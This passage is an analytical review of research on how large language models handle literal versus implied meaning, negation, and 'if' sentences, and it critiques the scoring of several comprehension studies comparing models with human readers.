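# Literal Meaning, Negation and Implied Meaning in Large Language Models

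## Literal meaning, implied meaning and negation

The literal meaning of a sentence is what its words and grammar fix by themselves, and its implied meaning is what a hearer infers that the speaker meant beyond that. "Some students passed" is literally true as long as at least one student passed, even if every student did. But people who hear it in conversation usually conclude that not all the students passed, because a speaker who knew that everyone had passed would normally have said "all".

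Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, now answer questions, check documents and follow instructions in ordinary language. These tasks involve both literal and implied meaning. Suppose a summary of a medical trial reads "some patients recovered" when all of them did. The summary is literally true but misleading, because it implies that some patients did not recover. Whether a program that checks summaries should flag it depends on whether the program is meant to judge literal or implied meaning. Researchers have therefore asked whether models interpret literal meaning more reliably than implied meaning, and how well they handle "not" and other negative words. Their tests use definitions that linguists and philosophers worked out long before language models existed.

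### Truth conditions and entailment

Literal meaning is usually defined by truth conditions, the circumstances under which a sentence is true. To understand "Some students passed", a person only needs to be able to tell possible situations where it is true from those where it is false, and doesn't need to know the exam results. In logical notation, with S for "is a student" and P for "passed", the sentence is ∃x(S(x) ∧ P(x)), meaning at least one thing is a student and passed. "All students passed" is ∀x(S(x) → P(x)), meaning everything that is a student passed.

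Entailment is a relation between truth conditions. As the textbook *Invitation to formal semantics* (2025) defines it, sentence A entails sentence B exactly when every situation that makes A true also makes B true. "All students passed" entails "Some students passed", provided that there are any students. (With no students, the formula for "all" is true by default and the formula for "some" is false.) A counterexample, meaning a possible situation in which A is true and B is false, shows that an entailment fails. For instance, "All cats are animals" and "Some animals are black" do not together entail "Some cats are black", since crows could be the only black animals. All three sentences are in fact true, so anyone who judges the inference from general knowledge will wrongly accept it.

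### What speakers imply

A sentence can support both literal and implied conclusions. *Invitation to formal semantics* gives the example of a sentence from a web page that lists six languages spoken by the actress Natalie Portman. It follows that she speaks more than two. A reader will probably also conclude that she does not speak Russian, since otherwise it would have been on the list, but the sentence would still be true if she did.

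The philosopher H. P. Grice called conclusions like the one about Russian "implicatures". *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) starts from the idea that people who talk to each other mostly cooperate, contributing what the purpose of the conversation calls for at that moment. Under Grice's maxims, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear and brief. In his best-known example, a man standing by a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought it was shut. The driver may therefore infer that it is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell.

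The same reasoning takes a hearer from "some" to "not all":

1. The speaker used "some", though "all" would have been more informative and just as short.
2. A cooperative speaker who believed that all the students had passed would have used "all".
3. This speaker seems to know the results.
4. So this speaker believes that not all of them passed.

Linguists call the inference from "some" to "not all" a scalar implicature. The two words lie on a scale of strength, and choosing the weaker one suggests that the stronger one does not apply. "Or" behaves similarly. "Jane will visit France or Germany" is literally true if she visits both, but hearers often take it to mean that she will visit only one.

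A speaker can cancel an implicature but not an entailment. "Some students passed; indeed, all of them did" is consistent, while "All the students passed, but one of the students did not" is a contradiction. Grice added that context alone can cancel an implicature, and that what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implies is false, which is the problem with the medical summary.

Grice's larger aim was to correct an assumption shared by logicians and their critics, that "not", "or", "if", "all" and "some" differ in meaning from the corresponding logical symbols. He thought this was broadly a mistake, caused by neglecting the conditions that govern conversation. If he was right, "some" just means ∃, and listeners infer "not all" from its use in conversation.

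His derivation has a serious weakness, though, because it proves too much, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*. "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are also more informative than "Some athletes smoke", yet speakers who use the weaker sentence rarely if ever imply that these are false. The argument looks compelling for "all" partly because everyone knew beforehand what it should conclude. So no one has a procedure for computing implied meaning from a sentence as one can compute truth conditions from a formula. A test of implied meaning has to rely on what people conclude.

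Theorists disagree about whether literal and implied meaning can be cleanly separated. A well-known formula defines pragmatics, the study of meaning in use, as meaning minus truth conditions. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) traces the formula to the linguist Gerald Gazdar and describes two camps: some theorists hold that words and grammar deliver a minimal literal content without much help from context, and others hold that no such content exists until context has contributed. Work on language models mostly keeps the division for practical purposes. For example, *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) lists semantic and pragmatic language competence as separate abilities in its taxonomy of what models can do.

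### What speakers take for granted

"Ana has stopped smoking" entails that she does not smoke now. It also presupposes, or takes for granted, that she used to. The standard test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence. "Ana has not stopped smoking" loses the entailment but still suggests that she smoked in the past. The question "Has Ana stopped smoking?" also suggests this.

| Inference | Example | Survives negation of the sentence? | Can the speaker deny it without contradiction? |
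|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Ana has stopped smoking" → Ana does not smoke now | No | No |
| Presupposition | "Ana has stopped smoking" → Ana used to smoke | Yes | Only if the sentence is negated, questioned or otherwise embedded |
| Implicature | "Some students passed" → not all of them did | No | Yes |

A sentence is harder to judge when its background assumption is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) credits P. F. Strawson with the idea behind one definition: a sentence presupposes another if and only if the other is true whenever the first is true or false. By that definition, "Ana has stopped smoking" is neither true nor false if Ana never smoked. Bertrand Russell had treated the classic example, "The king of France is bald", as false because there is no such king. A test that allows only the answers "true" and "false" excludes the possibility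 that a sentence is neither, perhaps without its designers noticing.

### "Not", its scope and its relatives

Negation is part of literal meaning. In its simplest form, "not p" is true when p is false, and false when p is true. Logicians put negation at the edge of the whole sentence, as in "it is not the case that p", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) points out that languages almost never do this. Negation usually appears on or near the verb, and readers have to work out its scope, meaning how much of the sentence it applies to.

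"All guests did not leave" is ambiguous. It can mean that every guest stayed, ∀x(G(x) → ¬L(x)), or only that not every guest left, ¬∀x(G(x) → L(x)). If six out of ten guests left, only the second reading is true. This ambiguity differs from implicature because both readings are literal. LibreTexts' *Scope ambiguities* gives a mock argument that starts from the proverb "All that glitters is not gold", adds that a certain rock glitters, and concludes that the rock is not gold. The argument is valid if the proverb means that no glittering thing is gold, but not on the meaning people intend. English speakers generally prefer the "not every" reading of such sentences, but someone who complains that "All social features are not working" means that none of them work.

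"Not" also reverses the direction of entailment. "Ana owns a poodle" entails "Ana owns a dog", but "Ana does not own a dog" entails "Ana does not own a poodle". A reader who has learned only to infer "dog" sentences from "poodle" sentences will wrongly conclude from "Ana does not own a poodle" that she does not own a dog.

English can express negation without "not". Sentence negation reverses the truth value of the whole sentence, usually with "not". Affixal negation uses a prefix or suffix, as in "unlikely" or "harmless". An antonym such as "absent", meaning "not present", has no visible mark of negation. The logician Gottlob Frege asked rhetorically which of the thoughts expressed by sentences such as "Christ is immortal" and "Christ lives forever" were affirmative and which were negative.

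These forms differ in meaning. "Hot" and "not hot" are contradictory, so exactly one of them is true of any bowl of soup. "Hot" and "cold" are contrary, so they cannot both be true but can both be false, as they are of lukewarm soup. "Cold" therefore entails "not hot", but the reverse does not hold. Many words with negative prefixes are also contraries of their base words. An event with an even chance of happening is neither likely nor unlikely, and a person can be not unhappy without being happy. Other opposites, such as "odd" and "even" for whole numbers, have no middle ground.

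In conversation, a negated statement often implies more than it literally means. People who describe a friend as "not happy" tend to convey that the friend is rather unhappy, although the words also allow for a neutral mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on negation points out that "not sad" does not normally convey "happy", and attributes the difference to politeness, which favours understatement when the news is bad. "I don't think it will rain" likewise comes across as "I think it won't rain", though its literal meaning also covers someone who has no opinion.

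### Synonyms and paraphrases

Two words are synonyms, in the strict sense, if swapping one for the other never changes the truth conditions of a sentence. "Physician" and "doctor" come close. Two sentences are paraphrases if each entails the other, as with "The lecture came before lunch" and "Lunch came after the lecture". Negating a term paraphrases its opposite only if the two terms are contradictory. "The number is not odd" paraphrases "The number is even", but "The soup is not hot" does not paraphrase "The soup is cold". In everyday use, "paraphrase" means any rewording that preserves the gist, a looser standard with no formal definition.

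Even a good paraphrase can change what a speaker implies. Grice imagined a reviewer who, instead of writing that Miss X sang "Home Sweet Home", wrote that she produced a series of sounds corresponding closely to its score. The literal content is nearly the same, but the second version implies that she sang badly.

### How researchers test understanding

Most of the experiments use one of three formats or a mixture of them. In a truth-value judgement, the tester describes a situation and asks whether a sentence is true of it. In natural language inference (NLI), the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neither. The premise "The soup is cold" entails the hypothesis "The soup is not hot", but if the two are swapped, the correct label is "neither". A minimal pair is two items that differ in only one feature, such as the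 presence of "not". If the "not" should reverse the answer and a model gives the same answer to both items, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the model has learned about the topic.

Testers also choose between generating sentences from a template or logical formula, which settles the correct label in advance, and using free-form sentences, whose labels depend on human judgement. The same choice applies to semantic judges, programs that decide whether two texts mean the same thing or one follows from the other.

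The correct answer to a question can be hard to determine when the literal and implied meanings differ. If all ten students in a class passed, "Some students in the class passed" is literally true, but someone who takes "some" to mean "some but not all" will call it false, and can defend that answer. The conflict is starker in an NLI item with the premise "All the students passed" and the hypothesis "Some of the students passed", where the literal reading gives the label entailment and the implied reading gives contradiction.

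A sentence's implied meaning can also depend on the question it answers. "Some athletes smoke" can imply that not all of them do. But in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature, Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and her reply, "Some athletes smoke," implies that she does not know. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by telling people and models to answer strictly by logic, but the score then partly measures how well they follow that instruction. The tester can instead treat the majority answer of human readers as correct, but this counts the literal reading as a mistake wherever most people prefer the implied one.

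### Three claims about language models

The experiments bear on three claims:

- Models read literal meaning more reliably than implied meaning.
- Models handle constructed sentences better than free-form ones.
- Negation and synonyms are weak points.

The claim that models handle literal meaning well is hard to reconcile with the claim that they handle negation badly. "Not" contributes to a sentence's literal meaning, and strict synonyms share their literal meaning by definition. If models fail at both, "literal meaning" is too broad a name for what they are good at. Some apparent failures with negation, however, may come from picking up implied meaning. A model that treats "not happy" as equivalent to "unhappy" is wrong about the literal meaning, but it may be reading the phrase the way people usually mean it. Test items built on contradictory terms help to tell the two explanations apart.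 A whole number that is "not odd" must be even, with no middle case for a hearer to rule out, so a model that gets this wrong has misread the "not".

Comparing literal with implied meaning is also difficult because literal items are easy to construct from formulas, while implied ones mostly need natural wording and human judges. Unless an experiment uses the same type of sentence for both, a gap in results could just as well come from the difference between constructed and free-form sentences.

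## Simple comprehension questions and the dispute over people's and models' errors

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) put 40 yes-or-no questions to 400 people and seven language models. Each question followed a short text that seemed to contain the answer, which should make this a simple test of literal meaning. The article, published in its final form in *Scientific Reports* in November 2024, concluded that the models do not really understand language. A group led from Princeton then reran the questions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Much of the dispute is about what counts as an error when a question has both an intended answer and a reasonable unintended one.

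### Forty questions, 400 people, seven models

One of the texts reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary." The question is "In this context, did Mary deceive Lucy?", and the target answer is yes. Each text describes three or five people in affirmative clauses with common verbs such as "hug" and "kiss", and always uses names to avoid confusion over pronouns. The researchers left out negation because earlier work had shown that it hurts models' performance. The target answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half.

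The models were ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard, Gemini, Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral, in the versions available between December 2023 and February 2024. Each model answered every question three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to use one word, for a total of 1,680 replies. The 400 people each answered 20 of the questions three times. The researchers scored each reply for accuracy and each set of three replies for stability, which was 1 if all three agreed and 0 otherwise.

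Taken together, the models did no better than chance. ChatGPT-4 answered 83% of the questions correctly, Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, Mixtral about half, and Bard significantly fewer than half. Most models did worse when they could write as much as they liked. The share of items with stable answers ranged from 66% for Bard to 83% for Falcon, but stable answers weren't necessarily correct. Gemini, at 80%, was fairly consistent in giving wrong answers. People were mostly accurate and almost never changed their answers.

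The researchers inferred from this that models "lack a real understanding of language". They suggested that the models have no mechanism for building a sentence's meaning from its words and grammar, and only approximate the surface statistics of text. *Does your favorite Large Language Model really grasp what you ask it?* (Leivada, 2024), a summary by one of the researchers, described people as "performing at ceiling". This overstates people's accuracy, since only 51 of the 400 participants, about one in eight, answered every question correctly. That is surprisingly few for questions the researchers had designed to be as easy as possible.

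### Measuring people again

Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, suspected that people had done well partly because they could look back and forth between the text and the question. They gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half saw the text and the question on one page and answered 85.2% of the questions correctly. The other half read the text first, could not return to it once they saw the question, and answered 73.0% correctly.

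Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) reported in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, the preprint of the reply, that among the original models, GPT-4 had scored 81% and Falcon 76% with one-word answers. Both scored higher than the people who could not look back, but neither scored higher than the people who could.

Rakshit and colleagues prefer to compare models with the people who could not look back at the text. They argue that people normally take in language in order and reread only when they have failed to understand, so searching a visible text for the answer is closer to solving a puzzle than to comprehension. But they concede that a model has the whole text available while it answers. A person who can no longer see the text must remember which of up to five named people did what to whom, so the 12-point drop may well measure memory. The claim that GPT-4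 and Falcon outdid people therefore depends on a debatable choice of comparison group.

Rakshit and colleagues also ran o1-mini and GPT-5, two models trained to reason before they answer, and both got every question right. OpenAI had released o1-mini in September 2024, two months before the *Scientific Reports* article came out, so the article's conclusion was already out of date as a claim about what language models in general can do with sentences like these.

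One discrepancy in the human scores remains. Rakshit and colleagues put the original participants' accuracy at 90%, compared with 85.2% for their own participants who could see the text. They attribute the difference to two attention checks included in the original figure, such as "The door is red. In this context, is the door red?", but Dentella and colleagues state that they left these checks out of their analyses. Including them would not close the gap anyway, since if they made up 5% of trials and everyone passed them, accuracy would rise only from 85.2% to about 86%. Practice may explain the difference instead, since the original participants saw each question three times and the new ones saw it once.

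### Probabilities and a second look at the long replies

Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and with some models researchers can read these probabilities instead of asking for an answer. Rakshit and colleagues did this with Llama-2-70B, the same Llama 2 model that had answered 66% of the questions correctly. They compared the probability of each text and question followed by "Yes" with the probability of the same words followed by "No". The target answer was more probable on all 40 items. A general bias towards "Yes" or "No" cannot explain this, because it would have produced the target answer on only half of the items.

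The first group had already objected to this kind of evidence in work on judgements of grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, hold that reading off probabilities "is not a language task" because it yields numbers that researchers then have to translate into claims about language. This is a fair point if the question is what a user will be told, since users see only the reply. It is a much weaker defence of the 2024 conclusion, which was about what the models lack, because a model that ranks the right answer first 40 times out of 40 has in some form registered who did what to whom.

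The way the researchers asked the questions may partly explain why its replies were so much worse. Rakshit and colleagues conclude from the replies that the models received the questions one after another in a single conversation, where a repeated question can look like a hint that the last answer was wrong.

Scoring also affected the models' measured accuracy. One text ends "Andrew was laughed at by Molly", and the question was whether Andrew was laughed at. Falcon answered that yes, Molly had laughed at him, but the original coders marked this wrong. Rakshit and colleagues recruited 350 people to judge all 840 of the longer replies again, and overruled the original coding only where at least 80% of the judges agreed. By that rule, 191 replies marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong, which raises the models' accuracy on long replies by about 16 percentage points. The judges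 backed the original coding by the same margin on only 32.7% of the replies, which leaves some 38% on which they could not reach 80% agreement either way. These judges have no special authority on literal truth, and some of them may have read things into the texts. Even so, ordinary readers disagreed so often about whether an answer was correct that the task can hardly be called minimal.

The two sides had already had a similar dispute over whether models can tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, re-evaluated the first group's data and found the models much closer to people. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that the re-evaluation favoured the models by holding them and people to different standards. In a study relevant to both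 disputes, Rakshit and colleagues asked participants to rate sentences of the kinds that the 2024 article had used to show models' errors, such as "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which is grammatical according to syntactic theory. The participants' ratings conflicted with the theorists' verdicts on six of the seven sentences.

### The same questions in twelve languages

Members of the first group returned to the 40 questions in February 2026 in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026). They do not discuss the reply, whose preprint had been out for nine months, but their data are relevant to it. Native speakers adapted the items into 11 more languages, and the researchers tested 480 people along with GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3. In English, people scored an estimated 94%, Grok-3 91%, GPT-4o 82% and DeepSeek-V3 75%. People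 could see the text while they answered, and the researchers tested no o1-type model, so the study does not affect either of the reply's main results.

Two of its findings support opposite sides of the dispute. All three models gave answers at least as stable as people's in English, and Grok-3 was more stable than people in nine of the 12 languages. This weakens the 2024 case against models, half of which rested on their unstable answers. But models did far worse than people in some languages. In Japanese they scored between 51% and 59%, while people scored 98%, the highest human score in any of the languages. If the models' errors came mainly from reading sensible extra meaning into the texts, people should have made similar errors on the same Japanese items.

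The group's general view of models has also shifted. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), which Leivada and Günther co-wrote, describes models as accurate with literal meaning but weak on what people add to it. However, it still cites the 2024 study as evidence of shallow sensitivity to meaning.

### Three items worked through

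Rakshit and colleagues point out that 40% of the questions are about kissing, hugging or greeting, actions that people usually return. Both of their groups of participants and the original participants made more errors on these questions. Bard and Gemini also did worse on them, and Llama-2-70B's probabilities separated the two answers less sharply. The table compares one of these questions with two others.

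| Text | Question | What follows literally | What a cooperative hearer might add | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary." | Did Mary deceive Lucy? | Yes | Perhaps that the two deceptions are connected, which does not affect the answer | Yes |
| "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck." | Was Franck read to? | Yes | That John read aloud and Franck listened | Yes |
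| "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly." | Was Molly kissed? | Neither yes nor no | Yes, because Donna probably kissed her back; or no, because the speaker would have mentioned it | No |

In the first item, "Lucy was deceived by Mary" has the same truth conditions as "Mary deceived Lucy", so the text entails the answer, and no sensible inference supports a different one. The same is true of the second item, because if John read to Franck, then Franck was read to. Gemini nevertheless replied that it was impossible to say, and suggested that Franck might only have been present while John read to the others. This contradicts the text, which names Franck as one of the people John read to. Of the replies that Dentella and colleagues discuss, this one is the best evidence for their view.

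The third item is different. Write K(x, y) for "x kissed y". The text gives K(Molly, Donna), and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly, ∃x K(x, Molly). The text is true whether or not Donna kissed Molly back, so it entails neither answer. Dentella and colleagues accept that some people will take "kiss" as mutual and say yes, which they attribute to differences between speakers. But their own target answer, "no", also needs an inference, because a reader has to assume that the text reports every relevant kiss. A reader of the Natalie Portman page makes the same kind of assumption to conclude that she speaks no Russian. The phrase "in this context" is ambiguous, since it can mean "going by this text alone", which favours "no", or can be taken as a prompt to picture the scene, which favours "yes".

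The same difficulty arises with verbs other than "kiss". A text that says who avoided Franck leaves open whether Franck avoided anyone, but the target answer is again "no". Half of the test consists of items like this, where the strictly literal answer is "the text doesn't say", and the scoring tends to count that answer as wrong. Mixtral gave this answer when asked whether Molly had hugged John, after a text in which Mary hugs both, and the original coders marked it wrong. Moskvina and colleagues counted every "unclear" as an error.

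So a wrong answer is evidence of a failure of literal understanding only where the text entails the right one, as in the first two items. Even there, a person may have forgotten a name, and a model may have lost track during a long reply. A "yes" to the third item shows only that the reader's guess about Molly differed from the testers'. Some of the early models did fail on literal meaning by this stricter test. A reader who missed every question with the target "no" would still score 50%. Bard scored below that, so unless miscoding explains the shortfall, it also missed questions whose answers were in the text.

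## If-sentences in four languages

Several of the 40 comprehension questions were hard to score because readers drew inferences that the testers had not planned for. Morosi and colleagues tested such inferences deliberately, using sentences with "if", from which people regularly conclude more than the words guarantee. They compared the answers of 313 people with those of 25 language models. Their results are the clearest evidence that models are better at literal than at implied meaning, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the scoring counted as a mistake.

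### Three readings of "if"

Suppose Mary tells Paul, "If you mow the lawn, you'll get €50." Let p stand for "Paul mows the lawn" and q for "Paul gets €50". In classical logic, "if p then q" means ¬p ∨ q, that is, p is false or q is true. Mary's sentence is false only if Paul mows the lawn and doesn't get €50. If he doesn't mow the lawn, the sentence is true whether or not he gets the money, which logicians call vacuous truth.

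Most hearers take Mary to mean that Paul will get the money only if he mows the lawn. This strengthened reading is p ↔ q, which is true when p and q are both true or both false. It passes the cancellation test for implicatures, since Mary can add "You'll also get it if you do the dishes" without contradicting herself. The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described the inference in 1971, and researchers still disagree about its origin. *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* recounts that some derive it by Grice's reasoning, while others object that an implicature should require extra effort from hearers and this inference apparently doesn't.

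Hearers of "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven," by contrast, conclude that the pizza is there whether or not they are hungry, so the sentence amounts to q alone. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals, after the philosopher J. L. Austin's example about biscuits. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) connects this reading to the hearer's knowledge that the two halves of the sentence are independent, since hunger doesn't affect whether there is pizza in the oven.

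| Lawn | Pizza | Truth table (¬p ∨ q) | Strengthened (p ↔ q) | Biscuit (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowed, paid | Hungry, pizza there | True | True | True |
| Mowed, not paid | Hungry, no pizza | False | False | False |
| Not mowed, paid | Not hungry, pizza there | True | False | True |
| Not mowed, not paid | Not hungry, no pizza | True | True | False |

The three readings differ only when the condition is false. If Paul ignores the lawn but earns €50 by cooking dinner, Mary's sentence is true by the truth table but false on the strengthened reading. If a guest who isn't hungry finds the oven empty, the pizza sentence is true by the truth table, though the guest would reasonably think the speaker was wrong.

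Many philosophers doubt that even the literal meaning of English "if" follows the truth table. Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, adopt Robert Stalnaker's account, by which "if p then q" is true when, among the situations where p is true, q holds in the one most like the actual situation. On this account, Mary's sentence is not automatically true when the lawn is unmowed. But on both accounts, someone who knows only that Mary's sentence is true and that the lawn is unmowed cannot tell whether Paul got €50.

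### The experiment

Morosi and colleagues wrote 54 items each in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Half used conditionals of the lawn type and half used biscuit conditionals. In one English item, nobody has mowed the lawn, the flowers still need watering, and Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". The question is "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?" The target answer is no, which matches the strengthened reading. In a biscuit item, John isn't hungry, there is pasta in the fridge, and Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether there is pizza in the oven, and the target answer is yes.

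These are critical items, in which the condition is false, and they make up a third of the 54. The rest are controls, in which the condition is true. Their target is yes if the context makes the other half of the sentence true, and no if the context makes it false.

Each participant answered 18 of the items and nine unrelated filler questions in their native language, and typed their answers while the text stayed on the screen. The models answered all the items in all four languages in October and November 2025, with no instructions beyond the question. They ranged from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to small, old systems such as Falcon 7B.

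People and models did equally well on the control items. On the critical items, the researchers estimated that a typical model's odds of giving the target answer were about 33 times lower than a typical person's. People gave the strengthened answer to more than 88% of the lawn-type items and the biscuit answer to about 57% of the pizza-type items. Morosi and colleagues point out that an earlier English study, Evcen and Barner's *Already Perfect*, found similar rates of 82% and 58%.

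Language made almost no difference to the models' overall accuracy, which ranged from 63.9% in English to 65.2% in Catalan, although some models replied to Catalan questions in Spanish or English. The four languages are English and three Romance languages, so this result doesn't conflict with the poor results Moskvina and colleagues found in Japanese.

### Two fixed ways of answering

Morosi and colleagues sorted most of the models into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table and missed the implied meaning of both types of sentence. Eight others, including Llama 3.3, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast, treated every "if" as "if and only if", even in the pizza sentences. Three models varied, and Falcon 7B tended to answer yes to everything. DistilBERT, a small model that can only copy its answer from the input text, scored zero.

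| Way of reading critical items | Did Paul get €50? | Is there pizza? | Targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table | Can't tell | Can't tell | Neither |
| "If and only if" throughout | No | No | Lawn only |
| Biscuit reading throughout | Yes | Yes | Pizza only |
| Target answers | No | Yes | Both |

Llama 3.3 answered 35 of the 36 lawn-type items correctly (.972) and 6 of the 36 pizza-type items (.167). A model that said no whenever the condition was false would do about as well. The researchers describe GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4 Fast as differentiating strongly between the two types of sentence because their accuracy on the two differed by more than 60 percentage points. This measure is misleading, because a model that answers "no" to both types scores 100% on one and 0% on the other, which is the largest gap possible.

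A fairer measure is how much more often the answer is yes for the pizza than for the money. People said yes to the pizza 57% of the time and to the money at most 12% of the time, a difference of at least 45 percentage points. For Llama 3.3, the difference is only about 14 points.

The researchers also found that a model's design didn't predict its accuracy. Open models averaged 62.6% and closed ones 66.8%. Models with a single dense network averaged 63.6%, compared with 66.4% for those that send each input through only some of their parts. Models trained to reason scored 64.8% and ordinary generative models 63.8%.

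These averages must include the control items, because even Llama 3.3 averaged only 57% on the critical ones. A model that follows the truth table perfectly would score 67% on this scale, and one that reads every "if" as "if and only if" would score 83%, so the scale makes differences hard to see.

The grouping of the models does suggest an effect of training. Leaving out hybrids, which can answer with or without reasoning first, the study included eight models trained to reason. Six of them followed the truth table, and none consistently used "if and only if". Eight other models did consistently use it, and six of those had no reasoning training. (The study lists one of the six, GPT-4o-mini, as a reasoning model, but OpenAI released it before it had any reasoning models.) The numbers are small, and the reasoning models also tend to be newer and larger. Still, the direction matches *Entertain,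 then Cancel* (2026), which reports that thinking makes most models read "some" and "or" more literally. People also seem to need more thought to read "if" literally. In the experiments of *Already Perfect*, they reached the "only if" reading faster than the literal one, and used it more when they had to memorise a pattern of dots at the same time.

### What the scoring counts as a mistake

The strictly literal answer to every critical item is "can't tell", which the scoring counts as wrong. Morosi and colleagues coded people's answers as true, false or undetermined, but the models' answers only as true or false. Moskvina and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, had earlier counted "unclear" as an error too.

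Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 4 out of 36 on the lawn-type items and 1 out of 36 on the pizza-type items. If it had answered only yes or no, these scores would mean it claimed nearly every time that Paul got the money and that there was no pizza, which no reading of "if" supports. Most of its replies probably said something like "Mary's statement doesn't settle it". That is the correct answer on the literal reading, so a score near zero here is a sign of accurate literal reading.

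The wording of the question makes such replies more likely. "Based on what Mary says, is it true that…" resembles an exam question about what follows from a premise. Someone who wanted to know what Mary meant would more naturally ask whether Paul can expect to be paid. The phrase is awkward in some control items too. When Paul has mowed the lawn but the context makes it false that he got €50, Mary's sentence supports yes, but the context supports no, which is the target answer. People did worse on these items than on the controls with the target yes. Morosi and colleagues did not vary the question, so their results can't show whether a model failed to detect what Mary implied or detected it but disregarded it because of the phrasing.

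The same phrase casts doubt on the "if and only if" label. Asked whether something is true based on what Mary says, a literal reader may answer "No", meaning "That doesn't follow". If this answer is coded as "false", it counts as correct for the lawn and wrong for the pizza, which is the pattern of the eight models that supposedly read every "if" as "if and only if". Some of them may have read the sentences as literally as Gemini did and started their replies with a different word. Recoding the replies with a third category would show how many.

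There is also less evidence of literal skill than the article's description of models as "accurate semantic operators" suggests. On control items, the three readings of "if" give the same answer, and the context already supplies it, so a model can succeed without interpreting "if". *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) tested harder inferences with "if" and with words like "might" and "must", and found basic fallacies in every model it tested, though those models date from 2024 or earlier.

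Still, people who read the same texts as the models concluded much more often than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 that Paul got no money. A user who understands Mary's offer in the ordinary way would find those models' answers overcautious.

### People do not always say "only if"

The human rates in the study are not fixed for "if" sentences. In an experiment by Evcen and colleagues, 98 people watched Mary, who was wearing headphones, press three buttons that each played an animal sound. She then told someone, "If you press the blue button, it'll play a dog barking." Participants had to say whether the orange button also played a dog sound, and could answer "Can't tell".

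When Mary was replying to "Which of these buttons will play a dog sound?", 65% of the answers were no, the "only if" reading. When she was replying to "What will happen if I press the blue button?", 22% were no, and most people gave the literal answer. The percentages leave out the few people who said yes. What Mary knew also mattered. In another experiment, 72% of the answers were no if she had tried all three buttons, and 21% if she had tried only two.

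Knowing of another way to get the same result has a similar effect. In *Preschoolers Compute Literal and Pragmatic Meanings of Conditionals with Contextual Support*, Evcen and Barner told 30 adults stories that each included an "if" sentence. In one, the adults heard that a cat would find toys in a box if a boy bought some, and then that the boy had bought nothing. The adults answered that the cat would find toys 13% of the time, and 66% of the time when a girl in the story had already bought some.

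The lawn items don't mention another way for Paul to earn money or a question that Mary is answering. People had to supply the context from what they know about paid chores, and over 88% of the time they supplied the same one. The study therefore compares models with people in a setting that strongly favours "only if". It doesn't show whether a model would change its answer when the context changed, as people do. Testing that would measure sensitivity to context better than a single set of items does.

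The biscuit items raise a more basic problem because researchers disagree about which answer is literal. In a second experiment, Evcen and Barner used sentences such as "If the boy wants to read, he will find books in the box". When the boy did not want to read, adults said yes 83% of the time and four-year-olds 82%. Evcen and Barner count this yes as the literal answer, while Morosi and colleagues count it as the implied one, although they acknowledge that some authors call it literal.

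Morosi and colleagues have a better case than Evcen and Barner, because by the truth table the sentence is true when the guest isn't hungry and the oven is empty, so it doesn't literally mean that there is pizza. If Evcen and Barner are right, models that say there is no pizza are failing at literal meaning, and the study's main claim is half wrong. Morosi and colleagues' participants gave the target answer only 57% of the time, so "accuracy" on these items means agreement with a modest majority.

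### A bias towards the literal?

Morosi and colleagues propose that a single "decontextualization bias" explains models' trouble with meaning. Models with this bias rely on the form and literal content of language without fully using the context. Morosi and colleagues suggest that models acquire it because they learn language without the real situations in which people use it. If they are right, models should choose the literal reading whenever it competes with a richer one.

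The twelve models that followed the truth table kept to what the sentence literally says, while the eight "if and only if" models appear to have added to it. Concluding that there is no pizza because John isn't hungry means reading a dependence into the sentence that its words don't contain and common sense rules out. Other experiments have also found models that read in more than a speaker meant.

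Each of the twelve and the eight applies one reading to both kinds of sentence. Morosi and colleagues note this rigidity, but it is a different hypothesis from a preference for literal meaning, since a rigid model can err in either direction. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) found that models' judgments of how acceptable an "if" sentence is depend on both the probability of the second half given the first and the connection between them, though unevenly across model families.

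### What an "if" sentence takes for granted

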